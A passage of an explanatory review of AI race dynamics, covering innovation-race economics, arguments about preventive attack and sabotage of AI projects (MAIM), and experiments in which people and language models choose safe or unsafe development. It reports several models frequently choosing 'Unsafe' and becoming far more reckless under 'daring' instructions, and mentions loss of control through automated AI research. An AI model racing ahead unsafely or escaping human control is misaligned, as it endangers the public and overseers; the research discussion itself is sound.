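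Suppose there is an even chance that electric cars replace petrol cars in the next period, and an 80 per cent chance that somebody improves on any given invention before then. Each improvement raises quality by half. According to the formulas in Acemoglu's simplest example, a successful petrol invention is then worth 11 times as much to its inventor as an electric one, but only about 2.4 times as much to society, which also benefits when others build on the invention. The inventor loses out to successors, not to a rival in the same race. Rapid progress makes this worse, because early work on an alternative is more likely to be out of date by the time anyone wants it. A partial remedy is to have researchers who disagree about the future or care about things other than profit.

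In Letina (2016), *The road not taken*, firms choose among many approaches to a single innovation. Only one approach works, each is equally likely to be the one, and some cost more to try than others. Every firm that tried the right approach gets the innovation, so many firms try the cheap approaches and few try the expensive ones. Letina shows that in a large class of markets, firms always try too few approaches.

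To see why, suppose an approach has a one in ten chance of being right. If it is right, the innovation would be worth 150 to society, but the firm that owned it would gain only 90, because customers would get the rest. The approach would be worth trying for society if it cost less than 15, but no firm would pay more than 9. A subsidy for expensive approaches could close this gap, whereas a subsidy for research in general might just pay for more work on the cheap ones.

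### When rivals spread their bets

The firms in Letina's model try too few approaches, but they try more when they have more rivals or face tougher competition. One reason is that a firm in a crowded market earns less from its existing product, so it gains more by replacing it. If an innovation would earn its sole owner 100, a firm that earns 40 from its existing product would gain 60, but a firm that earns 10 would gain 90 and would pay for more expensive attempts. A merger never increases the variety of approaches and may reduce it, unless it also makes the firms more efficient.

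Rivals also avoid approaches that are already crowded. Suppose there are two equally fast routes to a prize of 100, and exactly one works. The favourite has a 70 per cent chance of being the right one. Two competitors will both choose it, since half of 70 is more than 30. If a third joins them, each can expect only 23, so one will do better on the other route. The chance that somebody succeeds then rises from 70 to 100 per cent. A single owner might have backed both routes anyway, but only if it recognised that its favourite could be wrong. The Mises Institute, which promotes free-market economics, describes a similar argument for competition, based on a model by the economist Bento. In the model, when nobody can tell how good an opportunity is without trying it, more firms are useful because they run more experiments.

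Unlike in the quick-or-deep example, neither route is faster here, so a researcher who chooses the less popular one does not necessarily arrive too late. Even when one project is faster, competitors may split between the two if the slower one keeps enough of its value when it finishes second. Suppose a deep success that comes after a quick one still earns half its usual payoff, and the quick researcher keeps the full 70. If B has chosen quick, A can expect 39 from the deep project and 33.6 from the quick one. The two researchers therefore choose different projects, and together they can expect 95, nearly as much as the 97.5 they would get if both chose deep. They split in this way whenever a late deep success keeps more than about 40 per cent of its value.

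For AI, the choice of method therefore depends on what developers think the winner will get. Developers who expect a better system to take customers from an earlier one have good reason to work on a slower, more promising approach. Those who expect the first AGI to bring a decisive strategic advantage have to take the fastest route, even if they think it will produce a worse system. The section on AI companies' behaviour covers whether they do in fact share one technical bet.

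A second team on the same project can also insure against the first team's failure. In the quick-or-deep example, it raises the chance of a deep success from 50 to 75 per cent, assuming the teams fail independently. That assumption might hold if failures come from bad management or an unlucky experiment. But if the 50 per cent is the chance that the deep method works at all, both teams will succeed or fail together, and their expected total from the deep project is only 65. They would do better to take one project each, for an expected total of 69. Competition would still drive both to the quick project, where their expected total is 67.2, only slightly less.

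Mergers and joint ventures can stop a race for the quick project. If A and B agreed to share everything they earned, each could expect 48.75 when both chose deep, and a researcher who switched to quick would get only 34.5. Bryan and colleagues therefore suggest letting competitors form research joint ventures, as well as subsidising long-term projects and promising to buy an invention at the value it had before rivals made theirs. But a merger can reduce the number of approaches. In 1998, the US Department of Justice blocked a merger of Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman that would have cut the Pentagon's suppliers of aircraft and electronic systems from three to two. According to Letina, the department worried less about how much the companies would spend on innovation than about losing a different approach to the problem, because most of the money came from the Pentagon.

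## Arguments about whether a race leads to attack or war

A state that falls behind in an AI race can gamble, change its method or give up, as a firm can in a patent race, but it can also damage the leader's project. A preventive attack uses force or sabotage to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, lists the possible targets in his chapter of Kreps and colleagues: laboratories, chip factories, data centres, power stations, the models and the people who build them. The methods range from missiles and assassination to hacking that the victim may never notice. Whether a government that fears losing an AI race would attack depends on how large a shift in power it expects and whether it thinks an attack would prevent that shift.

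### Why a promise of later restraint is worth little

War is costly, so two governments that could foresee its result would both do better to agree on that result without fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asked why they sometimes fight anyway. One of his answers is that a state growing stronger cannot commit itself to behave later as if it were still weak.

Suppose A and B are in dispute over something worth 100. If they fought today, each would have an even chance of winning and would lose 10 in the fighting, so each could expect 40 from a war. But A expects B to complete a weapon next year that will cut A's chance of winning to 20 per cent. B could then expect 70 from a war (80 minus 10), so it would concede no more than 30. A can expect 40 by fighting now and at most 30 by waiting, so it attacks. Each side can expect 40 from that war, when an even split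 would have given each 50.

B would promise today to keep to the even split, but the promise is not credible, because B will do better next year by breaking it and no court can stop it. A could safely wait if the shift were smaller. If A's chance of winning fell only to 40 per cent, B would concede as much as 50 to avoid a war. In this example, A attacks if it would lose more from the shift in power than the two sides together would lose by fighting. A would lose 30 from the original shift, and the two sides would lose 20 by fighting.

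Nuclear weapons make war far more destructive. If each side would lose 200 by fighting over a dispute worth 100, no shift in power could justify a war, because even a fall from certain victory to certain defeat would lose a state only 100. But a state might lose only 2 by carrying out covert sabotage, so sabotage can still be tempting. And a government that thinks its survival is at stake will value the dispute at far more than 100.

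### When a government can only guess at its rival's progress

In the example, A knows that the weapon is coming. Suppose instead that A thinks the chance of that is *r*, and expects the even split to last if the weapon never appears. Waiting is then worth at most 30*r* + 50(1 − *r*), or 50 − 20*r*, which is less than 40 when *r* is above one half. Because A's choice depends on its estimate of B's progress rather than on B's actual progress, A will attack a harmless programme if it thinks the programme is nearly finished, and will ignore a dangerous one if it thinks the programme is stuck.

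In *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016), Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe model one state that is working on a bomb and another that sees its progress only imperfectly. The second state may attack when it suspects that the programme is close to success, and that suspicion can be wrong. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 partly because it believed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, which had in fact ended in 1991.

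Intelligence agencies know what a nuclear programme has to produce and roughly how much enriched uranium a bomb needs, but nobody knows the equivalent for superintelligence. If everyone knew that B's project would take five years, A could spend most of that time negotiating and still attack before the end. But if the project might succeed in any month, A can never be sure of having another chance to stop it.

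B cannot easily calm these fears. Fearon's other main explanation for war is that governments have private information and reasons to misrepresent it. A country close to a breakthrough would want to appear far from one, so its denials prove little. Meanwhile, its companies may be telling investors that the breakthrough is near. Mueller advises a leader with a nervous rival not to oversell what AGI could do for its armed forces, but he admits that the US government has little influence here compared with companies that profit from high expectations.

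Bas and Coe's earlier *Arms Diffusion and War* (2012) suggests that the gap between the competitors matters too. When neither side has a new weapon yet, war is more likely if one side is much more likely than the other to get it, and if both expect a war once either does. Evenly matched rivals should therefore have less reason to attack each other. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of safety, however, a narrow lead made the leader reckless. A third country that helped the trailing country catch up might therefore reduce the risk of an attack but increase the risk of an accident.

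In Vally Koubi's *Military Technology Races* (1999), states adjust their research effort according to whether they are ahead or behind, as firms do in the economic models. But a firm that leaves a patent race loses only what it has spent, whereas a state may later face the weapon it failed to build. Suppose a laggard must spend 30 for a 20 per cent chance at a prize of 100. If the winner would take nothing from it, it should quit, because the chance is worth only 20. If the winner would use the weapon to take 80 from it, winning leaves it 180 better off than losing, so the chance is worth 36 and it should continue. The finding that a tiny lead can end a patent race is therefore a poor guide to how a government that fears attack would behave.

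### Using the threat of sabotage to prevent a bid for dominance

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang predict that governments will follow this preventive logic, and they want to use it as a deterrent. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang headed the data company Scale AI at the time. They expect that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned a lead in AI into permanent dominance. Each would threaten to sabotage the other's project. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction that deters nuclear war.

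Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, restate the case and answer its critics. They most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which many AI systems design their successors without human researchers. A state that achieved this might leave its rivals far behind, or it might lose control of the result, which would threaten its allies as well. Promises would not help, because this is Fearon's commitment problem with a much larger shift in power. Russia, they write, would take no comfort from an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes.

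They also think sabotage is feasible now. The largest data centres cost billions of dollars and give off so much heat that they are hard to put underground. Most laboratories have poor security, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Protecting all of this would take time and money that a racing state would rather spend on AI.

MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence because states threaten to wreck a project before it succeeds, not to retaliate after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They want governments to discuss in advance what would provoke sabotage, to escalate gradually from mild measures, and to allow inspections. They also want governments to avoid protecting their projects so heavily that rivals see it as preparation for a bid for dominance. The aim is to give states some years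 to negotiate limits and ways of checking them. Critics call the threat of sabotage coercive, but Hendrycks and Khoja think the coercion begins with the state that seeks total dominance.

### Whether racing defeats its own purpose

Others use the same logic to argue that no state should start such a race. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) begin with two assumptions that might lead the United States to race: superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and states act rationally to ensure their own survival. If both are true, China would see an American project as a threat to its survival and might go to war to stop it. A government that doubts the advantage has less reason to fear an attack, but also less reason to race. Katzke and Futerman add that a race would increase the risk of humans losing control of the system and of harm to the winner's own democracy.

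Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against Racing to AGI* (2025) that racing isn't in any major power's interest. They think it would increase the risk of nuclear war and leave less time for safety research, while the benefits of winning may be smaller than advocates of racing expect. They prefer cooperation, perhaps supported by carefully designed deterrence. In a later paper with Matthew Rendall, they apply this argument to Leopold Aschenbrenner's plan for an American victory. They say Aschenbrenner seems to assume that China would let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking, and that the United States could then either intimidate China into accepting its terms or disarm it and overthrow its government without unacceptable harm. They also point out that an American monopoly on superintelligence could help a dictator take power in the United States.

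Rendall and colleagues expect a race to make accidental escalation more likely even if nobody plans an attack. Governments might automate more of their nuclear decisions. The Soviet "dead hand", a system for automating launch decisions, is a precedent. Each side might also overestimate its own strength because the other had secretly hacked its weapons, and both could then enter a war expecting to win.

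However, states can still face a prisoner's dilemma when racing risks war. Suppose a state's payoff is 100 for winning, −100 for losing and zero for mutual restraint. If two equal rivals race, with a 10 per cent chance of a war that lowers each state's payoff by 500, each can expect −50. Both would prefer mutual restraint. But a state that holds back while its rival races to victory gets −100, so it should race too unless the chance of war is above 20 per cent. The argument from shared assumptions is therefore a better reason to seek an agreement than to stop alone.

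China also may not share these assumptions. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, notes that influential people in China seem more doubtful than their American counterparts that large language models will lead to superintelligence. A sceptical rival would have no motive for a preventive attack, even if the United States were convinced that the race would decide everything. Alternatively, China might follow closely behind. Mueller thinks Chinese leaders might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, expecting to put it to better use themselves. They would then want to spy on American laboratories, so sabotaging them would be counterproductive. This protection against attack would weaken if American officials convinced Beijing that coming second meant subjugation.

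### Whether going faster would steady the balance

The political scientist Sarah Kreps thinks the danger lies in the long wait for AGI. In her chapter in Kreps and colleagues, she argues that states misjudge one another when they can't tell how capable their rivals are, what those rivals intend or what they would fight over. She compares the present to the years from 1945 to 1962, when similar doubts contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Kreps expects AGI to take another 15 to 30 years and would prefer a quicker and more open approach, which would give governments less time to make such mistakes.

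Kreps also expects AGI to be useful for diplomacy. It could, for instance, predict the economic effects of sanctions or how an opponent would interpret a blockade. Governments and companies could keep their own systems but agree on common ways of testing them and presenting their forecasts. Even rivals that distrusted each other might then expect similar consequences from the same move. Her proposal requires enough openness for others to follow progress through published tests and estimates of computing power, but it does not require access to the models' designs. She accepts that a state that discloses more than its rival may put itself at a disadvantage, and that China might prefer secrecy.

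Rapid progress without openness would probably make matters worse, because the faster a rival improves, the more misleading a six-month-old intelligence report about it becomes. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, argues in the same volume that the ideas and diplomacy that stabilised the Cold War took a long time to develop, whereas the strategic position in AI could change within weeks or months.

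Better information would not remove the commitment problem either. In the earlier example, A leaves B alone while it thinks B has a 30 per cent chance of completing the weapon. If perfect openness revealed that B was certain to complete it, A would attack. Openness prevents wars that start from exaggerated fears, but it could provoke one if the fears are justified. Kreps's argument is therefore most convincing if AGI gives its first owner only a modest military advantage.

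### Whether anyone could detect the project in time

In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis tests deterrence by sabotage against conditions drawn from earlier work on deterrence. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, favours halting the development of superintelligence. Abecassis agrees that governments won't simply accept the consequences of unlimited AI development, but he doubts that threats of sabotage would be stable or effective. For the threat to work, a government must be able to tell when its rival crosses a clear line, and must have the means and the will to respond. The harm to the rival must also outweigh what it hoped to gain.

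Detection is difficult because the decisive work happens in software. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that states could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. Abecassis calls this circular, because a government would need the inspections to know when to carry out the threat. The government could threaten something unrelated to AI instead, but that would look like blackmail.

Spies might supply some of the missing information. Hendrycks and Khoja note that intelligence agencies need little justification to watch a rival's AI projects, and IAPS expects American security to be too weak to keep China from following technical progress. The same weakness would let China steal the models, which would reduce its need to destroy them. Michael Mazarr of RAND, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that intelligence about AI would be reliable enough to justify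 starting a war. For example, a government might know that a rival had trained a new model without knowing whether the model could do research on its own.

### Where the line would be

Wildeford and Oscar Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that nuclear deterrence has an obvious trigger: a nuclear attack by one country on another. Hendrycks proposes fully automated AI research as the trigger for MAIM. Abecassis thinks this trigger would come dangerously late, because such research might produce a decisive advantage before anyone could respond. A state could also approach that point in small steps, none of which seemed worth a crisis. An ordinary improvement in a model's programming ability, useful to any software company, also makes the model better at AI research. Developers often cannot predict what a new model will do, and they can add abilities after its initial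 training.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most forecasts allow months or years between automated research and superintelligence, which would leave time to act. They also argue that deterrence does not need an exact threshold. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has taken down the US power grid.

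A vague threat can deter, but when a power grid fails, everyone notices and only the response is uncertain. With automated research, a government might not know whether its rival has done anything at all. A vague line would then leave the two governments disagreeing about whether either had crossed it. Mueller describes a drawback of exact lines too, which is that they show an opponent how close it can safely come.

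Abecassis would move the line much earlier, to the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Both are easier to observe than a model's abilities, and stopping them would leave more room for error. But stopping them would also delay many benefits of AI, and a government might find it harder to justify attacking a half-built data centre than a project about to make its owner dominant.

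### Whether sabotage could stop a project

Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Sabotage may only cause delay. Abecassis notes that developers monitor training closely and can return to an earlier saved copy if an attacker corrupts a run. Malicious software might destroy chips, but the chips vary in kind and belong to different companies, and engineers could turn off the power before the damage spread. He adds that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached.

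The threat of sabotage may not deter a government that expects a very large prize. Suppose the government values dominance at 100 and a programme costs 30. If sabotage stops the programme with probability *s*, the programme's expected value is 100(1 − *s*) − 30, so the threat deters the government only if *s* is above 0.7. If the government values dominance at 1,000, *s* must be above 0.97. The belief that dominance is very valuable makes a rival want to sabotage the programme, but it also makes the government willing to continue at poor odds. In a commentary on MAIM, Mazarr, Mueller and their colleague Iskander Rehman similarly objected that a state that halts its programme to avoid sabotage loses the programme anyway.

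Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even if a rival keeps going. Sabotage would slow the rival, and paying for protection would leave it with less money for research. If the rival refused talks and inspections through several rounds of mild sabotage, other states would know that it was hostile and could justify stronger action. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that a state which expected all this would try for dominance.

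An attack that delays the leader could give safety researchers more time, but it could also change who leads. If a laggard six months behind sets the leader back by eight, it will be two months ahead, and the former leader will have the same motive to attack. Mueller warns that a threat to respond in kind may not deter a laggard, which may be willing to lose its own weaker programme in exchange for damaging a better one.

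### Keeping a small attack from becoming a war

Mueller considers wars between great powers the easiest to deter, because everyone knows they would be terrible. He worries more about small, deniable attacks, which seem to carry little risk but could escalate. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM does not depend on knowing who carried out an attack, since the project is wrecked either way. But a government deciding how to respond does need to know, because it might otherwise blame the wrong country or mistake an ordinary software fault for sabotage. Mueller therefore recommends investing in ways to trace attacks, which would help any strategy without threatening anyone.

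Mild sabotage is supposed to warn a rival before anything worse happens, but the rival may see it as the start of a larger assault. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that superintelligence projects carry a serious risk of escalation, but they attribute that risk to the race and say that agreed steps would reduce it. They acknowledge that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' models. Such a country would also have few AI projects for rivals to sabotage in return.

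In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash developed a framework of the factors that would push states towards a preventive attack. Burdette, Mueller and two colleagues gave their judgement in the title of a 2025 article, *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't*.

Even Rendall and colleagues, who oppose racing, see reasons to doubt that a race would lead to an attack. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine the United States or China attacking a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. But they point out that the United States accepted some risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. They think a government would be most likely to take such a risk if it could see that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself. A race could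 also make a crisis over Taiwan, which produces a large share of the world's advanced chips, more likely to end in war.

The two camps give conflicting advice about protecting AI projects. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and prepare for hostile uses of AI, without trying to win the race or slow it down. Resilience makes an attack less tempting because the attack is less likely to achieve much. Hendrycks and Khoja want rival projects to stay visible and vulnerable, because heavy protection removes the check on a project's owner. Protection also takes time to build, and a rival that expects sabotage to become impossible in two years has a reason to attempt it now.

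## Laboratory experiments and war games

Some of the models and arguments described so far assume that competitors calculate exactly, and others assume that they copy whoever is doing well or react aggressively when a rival pulls ahead. Researchers cannot run controlled experiments on the governments of the United States and China, so they have watched volunteers, language models and policy specialists play simplified races.

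Tournament experiments suggest that people take more risks when doing so improves their rank, when they are unlikely to win, or when the winner takes more of the prize. Few of these experiments resemble a technological race with many rounds, but Daniel Zizzo's *Racing with uncertainty* (2002) used a repeated patent race in which the technology was uncertain. A recent experiment adds a choice between speed and safety.

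### A race for £2

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which online volunteers played in pairs, each running a company in a race for "technological supremacy". The game adapts the model by Han and colleagues in which reckless developers work faster than careful ones. In each round, a participant chooses Safe development, which moves the company one step forward, or Unsafe development, which moves it one and a half. Both participants choose at the same time, then see each other's move, progress and accumulated risk. From the fifth round on, each round has a 20 per cent chance of being the last, so races last nine rounds on average and participants don't know when they will end.

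If both players choose Safe, each earns 1 unit of experimental money that round, and if both choose Unsafe, each earns 2. If they choose differently, the Unsafe player earns 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. Whoever has gone further at the end wins 100 units, worth £2, and a tie splits the prize. But the winner may suffer a setback that wipes out all their earnings from the race. The chance of a setback is the share of rounds in which the winner played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. With a maximum of 60 per cent, for example, a winner who played Unsafe in a third of the rounds has a 20 per cent chance of a setback. The loser keeps their round earnings and faces no risk.

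The formulas of Fernández Domingos and Han give these expected earnings for participants who never change their choice.

| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | Unsafe against Safe | Safe against Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 |

At 10 per cent, Unsafe is the better choice whatever the rival does, and two participants who both choose it earn slightly more than two who both choose Safe. At 60 and 90 per cent, the game resembles the stag hunt, because each participant does better by matching the rival's choice.

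Participants could change their choice between rounds, however, which makes restraint harder. Suppose the maximum risk is 60 per cent, the race lasts nine rounds and the rival always plays Safe. A participant who plays Unsafe once will win by half a step with a 6.7 per cent risk of a setback, and can expect 103 units instead of 59. If the maximum risk is 90 per cent, the same move carries a 10 per cent risk and still brings an expected 99 units.

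### What the participants responded to

Fernández Domingos and Han publicly registered their main predictions before collecting the data. They expected participants to play Safe more often at a maximum risk of 90 per cent than at 60 per cent. They also expected participants' taste for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to influence how often they played Unsafe. The data supported neither prediction. From the second round on, participants played Unsafe 56 per cent of the time at both levels of risk, and their choice of gamble barely predicted how often they did so.

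The arithmetic above makes the first result less surprising. A participant who wanted to win by a small margin needed only one or two Unsafe moves, and these added fairly little risk even when the maximum risk was 90 per cent.

After seeing these results, Fernández Domingos and Han added the group with a maximum risk of 10 per cent. Its members played Unsafe 64 per cent of the time, a statistically significant difference from the other two groups. But they also played months later, and 69 per cent of them were South African, compared with 23 per cent of the group with a maximum risk of 60 per cent. In the main analysis, which adjusts for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the difference between the groups is no longer significant.

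That analysis used 2,888 decisions by 338 participants to identify other predictors of an Unsafe choice. Its coefficients measure changes in the logarithm of the odds. The *p*-value is the probability of a result at least as strong if the predictor made no difference.

| Predictor of an Unsafe choice | Coefficient | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|
| The rival played Unsafe in the previous round | 0.607 | 0.002 |
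| Each step ahead of the rival, if both had just played Safe | −0.296 | 0.048 |
| Change in the effect of each step ahead if the participant had just played Unsafe | +0.466 | 0.011 |
| The participant played Unsafe in the first round | 0.217 | between 0.05 and 0.1 |

A coefficient of 0.607 multiplies the odds of playing Unsafe by about 1.8. For a participant in a level race who has just played Safe and would otherwise have an even chance of playing Unsafe next, seeing the rival play Unsafe raises that chance to about 65 per cent. The next round's payoff cannot explain this, because Unsafe always earns 1.4 units more than Safe. The participant may be trying to recover the half step just lost, or may simply be responding in kind.

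The evidence on position is weaker. After both players had chosen Safe, a participant one step behind had about a 57 per cent chance of playing Unsafe if a level participant had an even chance. The coefficients imply the opposite for participants who had just played Unsafe against a Safe rival. Each step ahead adds 0.17 (−0.296 plus 0.466) to their log-odds of playing Unsafe again, so those in front were slightly more likely to do so. In a simpler analysis that assumes position affects everybody equally, the effect is close to zero. The title's claim that falling behind drives unsafe development therefore goes further than the results.

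These findings are exploratory, because Fernández Domingos and Han looked for them only after their planned tests had failed. The fullest version of the analysis has ten predictors besides the participants' personal characteristics. If none of them mattered and the tests were independent, there would still be a 40 per cent chance that at least one had a *p*-value below 0.05 by chance. The effect of the rival's last move remains statistically significant after a correction for ten tests, but the effect of position does not. The *p*-value for position also rises to 0.113 if the analysis leaves out the participant's first move.

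Even the effect of the rival's last move depends on the method. In the preregistered type of analysis, which gives each pair of participants its own baseline, the coefficient drops to 0.282 (*p* = 0.057). This analysis may understate the effect, since participants were paired at random and a pair could become unusually reckless because the players provoked each other. Neither method proves that one move caused the next, because a participant's choice can depend on everything that has happened in the race.

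These participants had far less to lose than a company or government would. A setback cost a winner a little over £2, and everyone who finished earned a fixed £2 regardless. A company's directors would also argue about the risk and take advice. The words "Safe" and "Unsafe" on the screen may have made some participants more careful than neutral labels would have.

A more serious limitation is that the risk falls only on the winner. When the maximum risk is 90 per cent and the rival always plays Unsafe, a participant does best by deliberately losing. Playing Safe in the first round and Unsafe afterwards leaves the participant half a step behind, with 16.6 units and no risk, whereas matching the rival throughout yields an expected 6.8 units. The winner is like a company that might ruin itself by launching a faulty product while its slower rival survives. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues'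 model, by contrast, the catastrophe is shared, and a firm that drops out suffers as much as the others. The experiment therefore cannot show whether fear of a shared catastrophe would restrain anyone.

Finally, every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot show that competition made people more reckless than they would have been developing the technology alone. It does offer some evidence that, once a race is under way, one competitor's recklessness encourages the other's. If companies react in the same way, checking that rivals are taking precautions may do more good than warning each company about its own risks.

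### Language models in the same race

In August 2026, Fernández Domingos, Han and other researchers reported what happened when language models played this game. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam et al., 2026) tested seven models, each playing against a copy of itself. Two came from OpenAI (GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano), three from Google (versions of Gemini Flash and Flash-Lite) and two from Anthropic (Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5). All except the Claude models belong to their developers' lighter product lines, although the paper's subtitle calls the models "Frontier LLMs".

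The table gives the percentage of Unsafe choices at each maximum risk for the five models that have separate figures. The first row comes from an evolutionary model of the game, in which players tend to copy strategies that earn more. The figures for people exclude the first round.

| Player | 10% risk | 60% risk | 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary model | 99 | 98 | 2 |
| People | 64 | 56 | 56 |
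| GPT-5-nano | 12 | 15 | 15 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58 | 50 | 57 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 72 | 54 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100 | 80 | 70 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84 | 71 | 63 |

Neither people nor any of these five models made the sudden switch that the theory predicts. The evolutionary model came close to the human results only when Fernández Domingos and Han assumed that players hardly favour strategies with higher payoffs and often try other strategies at random.

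Claude Opus 5 did switch, playing Unsafe almost every time at 10 per cent and almost never at 90 per cent. Its overall Unsafe rate of 33 per cent in the first five rounds implies that it also nearly always played Safe at 60 per cent. At each level of risk, it therefore picked whichever of the two simplest strategies, always Safe or always Unsafe, gave both copies the higher payoff. This is easier for two copies of the same model than for strangers, who cannot count on each other to make the same choice. Claude Sonnet 5 was more cautious overall, with an Unsafe rate of 22 per cent.

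People and models differed more in their patterns of play than in their average rates. Pham and colleagues grouped the first five rounds of every player's race by similarity and found eleven common patterns. People followed all eleven, while Claude Opus 5 followed only two, and 95 per cent of GPT-5-nano's races fell into three. GPT-5.4-nano had nearly the same average as people, 54 per cent against 56, but more than half of its races fitted none of the patterns.

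The models also seemed to respond to different things. In a statistical analysis of what best predicted each player's next move, the rival's last move accounted for 48 per cent of the predictive weight for people, 51 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5 and only 4 per cent for GPT-5-nano, for which the gap between the players mattered most. Instructions had a much stronger effect than any of this. Pham and colleagues described the company's executive to the model as anything from very cautious to very daring. Moving from the first to the second raised the rate of Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model, whereas people's own taste for risk had made almost no difference.

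Pham and colleagues tested only the two OpenAI models in larger races of three to five companies. GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 16 per cent of the time with three companies, 27 per cent with four and 22 per cent with five. GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 84 and 87 per cent. Adding competitors did not steadily increase unsafe play, but the experiment is a poor test of this effect because each average comes from only 30 races, and adding a company also changes the payoffs and lengthens the instructions.

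With no instructions about risk, GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 20 per cent of the time when leading these larger races and 33 per cent when last. When it was instructed to be daring, the pattern reversed, to 63 per cent when leading and 50 per cent when last. Pham and colleagues suspect that this reversal is misleading, because a company that often plays Unsafe moves faster and is more likely to be in front. The same problem affects any attempt to find out whether leading or trailing AI companies are more reckless in the real world.

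It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues separately tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but correctly worked out the state of the race after a move only 22 per cent of the time and the expected payoff only 17 per cent. When they showed it the immediate consequences of each choice, its rate of Unsafe play rose from 52 to 61 per cent, though the rules had not changed. A larger model such as Claude Opus 5 might do much better.

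The results are therefore weak evidence about how human executives or ministers would act. They are more relevant to an organisation that wants to delegate such decisions to a model, or to use models as stand-ins for a foreign government in a planning exercise. The organisation's conclusions could depend on which model it chose and on a sentence in the instructions. Sarah Kreps hopes that AI will help governments predict how an opponent would interpret a blockade, but predictions from models like these would have the same problem.

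### Intelligence Rising

War games let players do more than choose between two buttons. Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game about the development of advanced AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports that three facilitators ran 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024, totalling almost 200 hours.

Players usually form four teams, such as the governments of the United States and China and the companies Alphabet and Tencent. In each turn, which represents two years, the teams negotiate, and then each chooses up to two policy actions of any kind and divides its AI researchers among projects. Teams can keep their choices secret, and the facilitator resolves all of them at once, often with dice. Research moves along a chart of technologies towards "radically transformative AI", which would change society as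 much as farming or the steam engine did. Each team has its own conditions for victory, but all of them can lose. A team that builds the most advanced AI rolls dice to find out whether it is safe, with better odds if someone has done the necessary safety research.

Most games had 8 to 12 players. Players included university students, insurers, AI company staff and think tank members. In at least 10 games, more than half of the players worked in AI development or governance, and in another 15, more than half were training to do so. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to worry about AI risk.

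In the typical game described by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, companies recruit researchers and race to advance the technology while telling governments how important safety is. American companies side with Washington and Chinese ones with Beijing. The governments respond late, and usually to the problems of the previous generation of AI. Theft of models or research secrets by hacking is among the most common events in all the games, and it often surprises teams that had neglected their defences. In about a third of the most recent games, China invaded Taiwan to take its chip factories. Losing the factories slowed AI development but did not stop it.

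Several teams often reached radically transformative AI in the last turn. In "quite a few" games, however, the side that was behind attacked first to stop the leader, and in a few games someone used nuclear weapons. Agreements to slow down were rare, and at least one party usually broke them in secret. No team delayed its most advanced AI because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitator offered that choice in almost every game. The games that ended well nearly always involved cooperation between rivals, and some included a pause before the last stage of development.

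The attacks are relevant to the dispute over preventive war, but they cannot settle it. Critics of racing such as Katzke and Futerman argue that a state would attack if it believed its rival was about to gain a decisive advantage. Players of Intelligence Rising have good reason to believe this, because the game's technology chart ends in an enormously powerful AI. Their behaviour suggests that people who hold this belief may well attack, but it is not evidence that AI would give a state such an advantage, which James Fearon disputes. Players also do not have to live with the consequences of starting a war.

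The players' refusal to delay is harder to dismiss, because many of them knew and cared about AI safety. But players who have spent an afternoon building a powerful AI may want to see what it does, and a bad dice roll in a game harms nobody.

### What the facilitators put into the game

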